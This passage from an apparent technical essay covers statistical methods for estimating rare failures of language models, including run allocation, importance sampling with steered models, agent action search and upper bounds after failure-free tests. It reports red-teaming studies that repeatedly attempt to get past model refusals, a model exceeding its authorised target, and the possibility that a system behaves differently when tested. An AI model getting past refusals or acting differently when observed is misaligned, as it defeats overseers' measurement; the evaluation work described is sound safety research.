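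The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, so a new kind of user could make the forecasts useless.

Jones and colleagues tried using the forecasts to divide a budget. An evaluator wanted to find the query with the highest elicitation probability, and could either generate queries with a cheap model or generate 10 to 100 times fewer with an expensive one. Forecasts from a small sample of each model's queries identified the better option in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the option that won more often was right in 54%. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

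### Predicting many attempts from a few

An evaluator who sees only passes and failures can still extrapolate if some prompts have failed. *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both assume that failure rates across prompts follow a Beta(a, b) distribution. The number of failures per prompt then follows a beta-binomial distribution, and both papers choose the a and b that make the observed counts most likely.

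For large N, the share of prompts that pass N runs in a row is approximately proportional to N^(−a). If the evaluator has made n runs of each prompt, the prediction is

share clean after N runs ≈ (share clean after n runs) × (n/N)^a

Suppose 40% of prompts have passed 100 runs and a is 0.3. About 20% should pass 1,000 runs, and 10% should pass 10,000.

Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, using several methods to get past two models' refusals. They then predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A method that treated each request's observed rate as its true rate was off by 12 points, largely because it assumed that a request with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed.

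This approach relies heavily on the Beta distribution having the right shape near zero, where there is the least data. It also implies that every prompt will fail eventually. The fit broke down in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which found some requests that succeeded on nearly every attempt and many that rarely or never did. Allowing for a group that never succeeds didn't fix the problem, so the study made no predictions beyond 100 attempts.

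False flags can also inflate these figures. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating requests unchanged appeared to work for 100% of them when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but for 50% when the judge was a language model.

The fitted distribution can serve as the prior for a split. With a = 0.4 and b = 4, a prompt that has passed 100 runs still has a 0.38% chance of failing the next one. But the fit can't rank prompts with the same record. If no prompt has failed at all, the best fit is a failure rate of zero everywhere, which doesn't help find one-in-a-million failures.

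#### The best split for prediction

How the evaluator divides the runs also affects the prediction. When Feng and colleagues varied the number of attempts per request at random, the error was larger than with an even split of the same size. Kazdan and colleagues instead gave each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far. They also proved that, for one simple way of predicting results after k attempts, the best number of runs for each problem in a large test is proportional to

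√(p(1 − p)^(2k−1))

This is highest when p is 1/(2k). In the running example, an evaluator who wants to know how many configurations would fail within 1,000 runs should give about 66% of the runs to D, 34% to C and almost none to A and B. A and B will almost certainly fail within 1,000 runs, so measuring their rates more precisely hardly changes the answer.

The best split for finding failures with 1,000 runs was very different and gave D none. A budget of 1,000 runs is also much smaller than the theorem assumes, since 660 runs of D would probably show no failures. On real data, Kazdan and colleagues could not clearly separate the benefit of their uneven split from that of the beta-binomial fit. In simulations, the uneven split helped most when there were many easy problems and a few very hard ones.

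### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling draws runs from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each run to correct for how much more often it appears than it normally would. Suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" once in 10,000 runs. It gives a harmful answer 1% of the time after that opening and never after any other, so its failure rate is one in a million.

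The evaluator makes 1,000 runs and forces the opening "Sure" in a random half of them. The other half use the remaining openings in their usual proportions. About five runs fail. "Sure" now appears with probability 0.5 instead of 0.0001, so each failure counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. The estimated rate is 5 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about five million runs to produce as many failures.

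In general, if P(x) is the normal probability of an output x and Q(x) is its probability under the new distribution, the estimate from k runs is

p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(x) P(x)/Q(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q can produce every failure that P can.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be far too low in most tests. Suppose the model also gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 runs after other openings, so its true failure rate is 11 in a million. The 500 runs with other openings will miss these failures 99.5% of the time, and the estimate will usually be about one in a million, one-eleventh of the true rate. In about one test in 200, such a failure will appear with a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to about 0.2%. The method works well only if the evaluator has a good idea of how the failures arise.

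#### Harmful answers from a steered model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), the new distribution comes from an unsafe version of the model. Angell and colleagues create this version by adding to the model's internal activations a vector that makes harmful answers more likely. They keep it close to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. The method requires access to the model's weights.

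The researchers first drew 10,000 ordinary answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 74% of the requests at least once, compared with 1.6% when it gave only its single most probable answer. Importance sampling largely reproduced the failure rates for individual requests with a tenth to a twentieth as many runs. It could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 runs.

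The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary runs had produced no harmful answer. It therefore provides little evidence about failures much rarer than one in 10,000, although the method also estimates their rates. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was five in a trillion, too low to check by ordinary sampling. A slight rewording of that request raised the estimate to 0.15%.

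Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, and harmless-looking changes often shifted the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator using these estimates to divide runs should therefore estimate the failure rates of several wordings of a request before giving it no runs. Estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted the highest failure rates among the other 70% fairly well.

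#### The five-nines study

Importance sampling can also change which inputs the evaluator tests. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, where "five nines" means a 99.999% success rate, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied it to templates for school mathematics problems. Each template had about 100,000 versions with different names and numbers, and a model failed a version if a majority vote over several of its answers was wrong.

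The failures clustered in a few versions. For example, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b on one template involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such clusters:

1. Draw versions of the problem at random and record which ones the model fails.
2. Make the names and numbers in the failed versions more likely in the next round.
3. Repeat for ten rounds, then mix in some of the original distribution so that no weight becomes extreme.
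4. Estimate the overall failure rate by importance sampling from the result.

This method needs no access to the model's internals, only inputs that the evaluator can vary piece by piece. The largest saving was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where a confidence interval of the same width took 156 times fewer runs. With the largest number of votes, the median saving across 17 model-template pairs was a factor of 4.6, and one pair showed no saving. With the smallest number of votes, the median was about 2, because random mistakes hid the clusters.

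The failures were more common than the one in 100,000 that the title suggests. One of the lowest rates was about one in 4,000, a little higher than D's, and Kim and colleagues left out pairs with too few failures to study. The method can't start until a run has failed. If one version in a million failed and each of the ten rounds had 1,000 runs, there would be a 99% chance of finding no failures at all.

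When the method does work, it learns a distribution that splits the runs unevenly, with most going to inputs that resemble past failures. This is good for estimating the overall failure rate, but someone who wants many different failures may find mostly the same one.

### Approaching a failure in stages

If failures vary in severity, the evaluator can use mild ones to find severe ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models write extremely long answers to prompts made of random tokens. They ran 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers, which set a length threshold. They then made small changes to those prompts, accepting only changes that kept the answer above the threshold, until they had 1,000 prompts again. They repeated this with a higher threshold each time.

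Each stage before the last keeps a tenth of the prompts, so the probability of reaching the final length is 0.1 for each of those stages, multiplied together and then by the share that reaches it in the last stage. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118 and finally 20,000. Using 3,700 runs, the estimated probability of a 20,000-token answer was 0.034%. The same number of ordinary runs would produce about one such answer on average.

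By the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-million event would take about 5,500 runs, which is more than 1,000 but far fewer than three million. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates agreed well with ordinary sampling in the four cases they checked, but they don't claim the estimates are accurate for much rarer events.

The method works through an ordinary paid interface, but it requires a score, such as answer length, that rises before the failure happens. A payment to the wrong account, for example, may have no milder version to guide the search. The estimate also depends on how the evaluator generates prompts. Using a different small model to generate them changed some results by up to a factor of 100, so the results are not estimates of how often users will see the problem.

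Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea within a single prompt. They pause many partly written answers at set points and group them by signals from the model's internal activations. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations. Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look risky. Then 50 continuations start from the risky pair, each with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and 50 start from the other 98, each with a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. The weights still add up to 1, and the estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that end in failure.

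This splits the runs evenly over groups instead of over answers. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average for any grouping, so a poor signal wastes runs but doesn't bias the result. An evaluator needs access to the model's internals to use their signal.

### Searching an agent's likely actions

An agent may repeat its most likely course of action hundreds of times before it tries another. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching through the agent's possible action sequences instead of sampling them. Its program, BOA, builds a tree whose branches are short pieces of text the model could write next. When a branch ends in a tool call, BOA runs the call in a test environment and continues from the result. It explores many early branches first, then goes deeper where the judge detects signs of danger.

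Longer sequences are always less probable, so a fixed cut-off would exclude almost every complete one. BOA instead keeps a sequence if its probability is at least ε times that of a typical sequence of the same length, where the evaluator chooses ε. The safety score is

S = (total probability of the safe sequences kept) / (total probability of all sequences kept)

A score of 1 means that every sequence above the cut-off is safe, but it doesn't cover sequences below the cut-off. For example, if ε is 0.001, the search leaves out a sequence that starts with a one-in-a-million choice and is otherwise typical.

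Lin and colleagues tested four models on 72 prompts from a benchmark for agent safety. BOA found unsafe sequences for prompts that models had passed when they always chose the most probable token. On prompts that all four models had passed this way, Llama-3.1-70B averaged a safety score of 0.88. The search took two to six minutes per prompt on average, and for most models it generated about as much text as 10 to 20 ordinary runs.

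The baseline, however, was a single run per prompt. Ten or twenty ordinary runs might have found many of the same failures, but the study didn't test this. The study also describes the score in its experiments as the share of explored sequences that were safe. Because the search is designed to follow dangerous branches, that share could be much lower than the chance that a normal run is safe. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking configurations than for estimating failure rates.

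BOA needs the model's token probabilities and a test environment where it can try several actions from the same point. An evaluator could run BOA first, record the configurations where it finds a realistic failure, and then give the ordinary runs to the remaining configurations, starting with the lowest-scoring ones.

### From estimates to a split

The greedy algorithm can use estimated failure rates in place of known ones, but it still won't assign ordinary runs to configurations that fail once in a million runs. In the running example with 1,000 runs, an extra run increased the expected number of failing configurations found by 0.00057. A first run on a one-in-a-million configuration would add only 0.000001, so the algorithm would assign that run only if finding this failure mattered about 570 times as much as finding any other.

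The split changes much more if the evaluator can make a rare failure common. Suppose that D's failure appears in 2% of runs of a steered model instead of 0.02%, and that these runs cost the same as ordinary ones. The best split of 1,000 runs is then:

| Configuration | Runs | Chance of finding its failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | 98.6% |
| B | 259 | 92.6% |
| C | 495 | 62.9% |
| D, steered | 163 | 96.3% |

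The expected number of failing configurations found rises from 2.65 to 3.50.

The evaluator still has to check that the original model could plausibly produce the failure. Jones and colleagues warn that a deliberate search can turn up behaviour too rare to occur in use, and can also miss behaviour if it is aimed at the wrong place. For a steered run, the weight P(x)/Q(x) helps with the first problem, because a very small weight means that the original model is far less likely than the steered one to give that answer. It doesn't help with the second, so if D also fails in a way that the steering doesn't make more likely, the 163 runs will probably miss it. Some ordinary runs of D may therefore still be worthwhile.

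## What does a result without failures show after an uneven split?

Suppose developers repair every failure that the evaluator found in A, B, C and D, and another 1,000 runs of the repaired system produce no failures. If all the runs used one configuration, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about 0.3% on its failure rate. A release decision requires a limit on the overall failure rate in use, Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ, where the deployment weight wᵢ is the share of real use in configuration i. That limit depends on how the evaluator split the runs.

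To derive it, take all the combinations of failure rates that would give a clean result at least 5% of the time:

∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ ≥ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that pᵢ is never larger than −ln(1 − pᵢ), gives Σᵢ nᵢpᵢ ≤ 3 (more exactly, 2.996). For all these combinations,

Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ = Σᵢ (wᵢ/nᵢ) nᵢpᵢ ≤ 3 × maxᵢ (wᵢ/nᵢ)

In the worst case, all the remaining failures are in the configuration with the fewest runs for its share of use. The 95% upper bound is therefore about three times the largest ratio of deployment weight to runs. A configuration with no runs could fail every time, so it adds its whole weight to the bound.

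The average of the ratios wᵢ/nᵢ, weighted by each configuration's share of the runs, is always 1/B. The largest ratio is therefore at least 1/B, and it equals 1/B only if nᵢ = wᵢB for every configuration. Running each configuration in proportion to its deployment weight thus gives the lowest possible bound, 3/B.

Suppose A, B, C and D each make up a quarter of real use, and all 1,000 runs pass. The even split then achieves this minimum of 0.3%. The plan that finds the most failing configurations gives D no runs, so D could fail every time, and the bound is at least 25%. A's 88 runs could also miss some failures, which raises the bound to 25.8%.

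Moving 50 runs from C to D would cut the bound from 25.8% to about 1.5%, and the expected number of failing configurations found would fall by only 0.02.

Averaging the limits for separate configurations can also give an overall limit that is too pessimistic. After an even split, each of the four configurations has a limit of 1.19% on its own, so the average is 1.19% too. But if all four failed that often, the chance of seeing no failures in any run would be about one in 160,000.

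With unequal weights, the even split no longer gives the lowest bound. If A, B, C and D make up 70%, 20%, 9% and 1% of use, the even split gives a bound of 0.84%, while 700, 200, 90 and 10 runs give 0.3%. With only ten runs, however, D itself could still fail up to 26% of the time. If D's failures are especially harmful, the evaluator can multiply each deployment weight by the harm of a failure and bound the expected harm instead. With equal use and failures in D five times as harmful as the others, the best split is 125 runs each for A, B and C and 625 for D. Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos (1993), in *On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing*, also used upper bounds on cost-weighted performance to compare random testing with partition testing.

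The bound still holds if the evaluator chose each configuration using only earlier passes and failures, because such a policy amounts to a fixed split until the first failure. Developers invalidate the bound if they keep changing the system until a test has no failures and then report only that test. If every version's failure rate is at the limit, each test has a 5% chance of having no failures, and ten tests have a 40% chance of including at least one with no failures.

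### Reporting zero

Some standard statistical methods give absurd answers when no run fails. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that ordinary bootstrap and Student confidence intervals can shrink to zero width if every observation is zero. Software that uses them may report a failure rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in one test, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is clearly a large improvement, but how low we can conclude the new rate is depends on the number of runs. For example, 100 runs without a failure would still be compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

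OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra did receive flags for serious misbehaviour, about half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if a specific behaviour never appeared in 54,000 independent runs, the upper bound on its rate would be about one in 18,000 for tasks of that kind.

Anthropic's audit of about 4,100 sessions is smaller and spread more thinly, with roughly two sessions per scenario. If a behaviour never appeared and every scenario were equally common in use, the upper bound on its overall rate would be about 0.07%. In any single scenario with two sessions, neither showing the behaviour, the rate could still be as high as 78%.

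### The best split for estimating the overall rate

If some runs fail, the evaluator can estimate the overall failure rate after an uneven split by averaging the rates observed in each configuration, weighted by deployment. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies this correction to language models that write code. It includes an adaptive method that moves runs towards groups of tasks with high or uncertain failure rates, then weights the groups by size. If no runs fail, the correction has no effect, because the observed rate is zero in every configuration and the average is therefore zero under any weights.

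The variance of the weighted estimate is

Σᵢ wᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ

Minimising it for a fixed number of runs, again with a Lagrange multiplier, gives

nᵢ ∝ wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives a configuration more runs if it is common in use or if its results vary a lot. When failures are rare, the number of runs is roughly proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so a configuration that fails 100 times as often as an equally common one gets ten times as many runs.

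With equal deployment weights, the Neyman split would give the original A, B, C and D 579, 264, 119 and 38 runs. The overall rate is 1.56%, and its standard error would be 0.30 percentage points, compared with 0.39 for an even split, which would need about 1,680 runs to be as accurate. But if the same Neyman split later produced no failures, the bound would be about 2%, because D has only 38 runs. D's failures hardly affect the estimate as long as they are as rare as the evaluator believes, and 38 runs without a failure do little to confirm that belief.

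In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the rule to reduce how many answers experts have to grade. A smaller model first answers every question ten times. The method groups questions by how much these answers differ in meaning and allocates more of the grading to groups where they differ more. On four benchmarks, it needed 15% to 28% fewer graded answers than random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

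On one benchmark, the approximate Neyman split lowered the mean squared error by 16% compared with random sampling. Splitting the grading evenly among the groups, or in proportion to their size, lowered it by about 9%. A split based on the larger model's true results, which no evaluator would have in advance, lowered it by 17%.

The method stays close to proportional sampling. It adds a constant of 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5, so the target number of graded answers per question in one group is never more than 1.67 times that in another. This protects against mistakes by the smaller model. The benchmarks measured ordinary wrong answers, so the savings may not carry over to rare failures, where the variance is hard to estimate well.

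### How much should a clean result change someone's mind?

An upper bound rules out high failure rates but doesn't show how strongly a clean result favours one plausible rate over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio. Suppose the failure rate is either p or half of p. The probability of n clean runs under the higher rate, divided by the probability under the lower rate, is

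Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Kaur applies the formula to AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. If p is 1%, Λ is 0.073, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 7% after seeing no failures. If p is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%. The result provides 3.8 bits of evidence in the first case and 0.38 in the second, measured as the base-2 logarithm of 1/Λ.

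The evidence needed depends on the stakes. Suppose the two rates are equally likely at first, and releasing a system with the higher rate would do 100 times as much harm as delaying one with the lower rate. To justify release, a result without failures must then lower the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 100. This takes 915 prompts if p is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

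Kaur also finds that when p is above about 0.13%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. Between about 0.13% and 0.27%, the clean result favours the lower rate more strongly than a single failure favours the higher one. Above 0.27%, a single failure also favours the lower rate, so the clean result is only stronger evidence for the same conclusion. At 1%, for example, the higher rate would produce about five failures on average and the lower rate between two and three, so even one failure is fewer than either rate predicts.

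The paper checks eight evaluation suites, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each, against requirements like these. Seven are large enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every prompt. None is large enough to do the same for a 0.1% failure rate, which takes 2,995 prompts. A model with that rate would have a 59% chance of passing every prompt in AdvBench.

Comparing two models is even harder. If one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference, and an 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model. These results depend on assumed failure rates and the number of prompts, and don't account for how good the prompts are. The suites also measure different things. One tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz.

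Prompts written from the same template give less information than independent ones. A common correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would give about as much information as 274 independent ones.

#### Skilled attacks and uneven splits

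The same calculation works for human or automated attackers who adapt to the model's answers. The strength of the evidence then depends on how often an attack would succeed against an unsafe model and how often against an acceptable one. If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single failed campaign provides 3.2 bits of evidence, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts with p at 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded 85% of the time against an acceptable model, five failed campaigns would provide only 2.9 bits.

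Kaur warns that a campaign of 100 messages, each based on the previous answers, counts as one trial. To measure the success rate against an unsafe model, the evaluator needs a model known to be unsafe, and few companies report such a test.

The bits of evidence from independent clean runs add up, so an uneven split can produce a large total while giving no evidence about some configurations. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether A, B, C and D all still have their original failure rates or whether repairs have halved all four. A run of A gives the most evidence on that question, so the best plan is to run A all 1,000 times. But if each repair could have succeeded or failed independently, a clean result would give no evidence about whether the repair worked in D. The evaluator should therefore calculate the evidence for each failure that could matter, as well as for the system as a whole.

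### Finding failures and delivering a reliable system

Finding many failures doesn't necessarily make a system much more reliable. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compare testing methods by the failure rate that remains after developers fix everything the tests reveal. They call a deliberate search for failures "debug testing" and random tests drawn from expected use "operational testing".

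Suppose cause j makes the program fail in a share qⱼ of real use, and a single test reveals it with probability dⱼ. If each repair removes its cause completely and adds no new failures, the expected failure rate after T tests is

Σⱼ qⱼ(1 − dⱼ)^T

In operational testing, dⱼ equals qⱼ. Debug testing does better if it makes the important causes easier to find. If it mostly reveals causes that rarely matter in use, testers can keep finding and repairing failures with almost no benefit to users. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

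In one of their examples, a program fails in 1.5% of use. One large cause accounts for 1 percentage point and five small ones for 0.1 each. Each tester has six tests and wants to reduce the failure rate to 1%, which requires finding either the large cause or all five small ones. A debug tester runs one test aimed at each cause, with a 50% chance of revealing each small one and a 1% chance of revealing the large one. This tester finds at least one failure 97% of the time but reaches the target 4.1% of the time. An operational tester finds at least one failure 8.7% of the time and reaches the target 5.8% of the time.

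In this example, debug testing still leaves a lower average failure rate, 1.24% compared with 1.44% for operational testing. The better method therefore depends on whether the developers want the lowest average rate or the best chance of meeting the target. It can also depend on the number of tests. In another example, debug testing is ahead after 400 tests because it quickly finds the largest cause of failures, but operational testing overtakes it after about 1,300.

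For A, B, C and D, the expected failure rate after repairs is Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ. The evaluator can minimise it with the method for finding failing configurations, giving each one the weight wᵢpᵢ. With equal deployment weights and 1,000 runs, this produces a fourth plan. The last column of the table gives the upper bound if the evaluator repeats the same split after the repairs and sees no failures:

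| Plan | Runs of A / B / C / D | Failing configurations found | Failure rate left after repairs | Upper bound after a clean repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 250 / 250 / 250 / 250 | 2.36 | 0.055% | 0.3% |
| Most failing configurations found | 88 / 285 / 627 / 0 | 2.65 | 0.047% | 25.8% |
| Neyman allocation | 579 / 264 / 119 / 38 | 2.15 | 0.062% | 2% |
| Lowest failure rate after repairs | 143 / 410 / 447 / 0 | 2.57 | 0.030% | 25.5% |

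The last plan gives more runs to A and B than the second because missing a common failure does more damage. It leaves the system most reliable, but repeating the same split without finding a failure would support almost no claim about reliability. Even with runs divided in proportion to use, demonstrating a failure rate no higher than 0.03% would take about 10,000 runs without a failure. Frankl and colleagues likewise argue that debug testing may improve the reliability of safety-critical software but can't demonstrate it.

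### Estimating what is still undiscovered

A test that finds some failures also gives a hint about how many remain. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the probability of something never seen before while they were breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. If n₁ kinds of event have each appeared exactly once in n random observations, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is

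n₁ / n

If many causes of failure have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. Suppose 1,000 runs drawn at random from real use reveal five causes of failure, two of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next run reveals a new cause is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%.

In the running example with an even split and equal use, the estimate averages 0.056%, very close to the 0.055% that remains undiscovered on average, but individual estimates are much less reliable. There is a 53% chance that no configuration fails exactly once, which makes the estimate zero even though C or D may still have an undiscovered failure. The estimate is always zero when no run fails.

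*STADS* (2018) therefore counts other things that tests reveal, such as paths through a program's code. If a new bug would show up only on a new path, the chance of finding a new bug is at most the chance of finding a new path. An evaluator of a language model might count kinds of behaviour instead, including harmless ones. If 5,000 random conversations contained 15 kinds of behaviour that each appeared only once, the estimated chance of seeing a new kind in the next conversation would be 0.3%. This estimate would not cover a rare failure within a kind that the evaluator had already seen many times.

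The estimate also applies only to tests generated in the same way. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes it as the chance that an attacker with no more resources and no better tool than the tester finds a vulnerability the tester missed. An attacker with more resources or a better tool could have a higher chance of finding one.

#### Too high with random tests, too low with adaptive ones

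One program run can reach hundreds of new pieces of code at once, which makes the Good-Turing estimate far too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which the 100th test takes a long, rarely used path. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the tests that reach at least one such element, which gives three tests out of 100 and an estimate of 3%. In experiments on eight programs, the median error with this method was about a fifth of the Good-Turing error.

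Adaptive testing can make standard estimates of the remaining risk much too low. Many fuzzers save any input that reaches new code and use it to create more inputs. This can raise the chance of finding a particular bug during testing, but the estimates assume that the chance stays the same. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this problem adaptive bias. They found that an engineer who relies on the standard estimates might stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the permitted risk.

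Lee and Böhme tested three estimators on adaptive fuzzing. For every program, one estimator underestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of at least 100 on average. The other two, including their own, usually gave estimates that were far too high. Overestimates waste testing time, but someone who relies on an underestimate can end up releasing unsafe software.

The bound for a result without failures across A, B, C and D isn't biased when the evaluator moves runs among them in response to earlier results, because the list of configurations and their failure rates stay fixed. If the evaluator instead keeps writing new prompts based on earlier answers, there is no fixed list with known deployment weights, and the bound no longer applies.

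### When the tests don't match real use

Every bound on the overall failure rate depends on the deployment weights. Suppose the evaluator makes 250 clean runs of each configuration because each seems to account for a quarter of use. If D turns out to account for 70%, the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.84%. Situations missing from the list are a bigger problem because they count as configurations with no runs. If they make up 2% of real use, the bound can't be lower than 2%, however many clean runs the evaluator makes of everything else.

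Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries to chatbots. On one measure of similarity in wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. The gap is partly by design, since most people don't ask chatbots for harmful help. The tests don't represent ordinary use, but they may still resemble what attackers write. Checking that would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

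Test prompts can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI built one of its test sets from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Its simulation with Codex tasks is closer to real use, although OpenAI's staff may use Codex differently from its customers.

Another way to match real use is to replay past conversations. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how OpenAI gives a new model past user conversations, with privacy protections, to estimate how it will behave after release. In a random sample of these conversations, each kind of use appears about as often as it did in the past. The sample can't include uses that become common only after the new model is available. And if a system behaves differently when someone is testing it, no number of test runs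 without failures can set an upper limit on its failure rate in real use.
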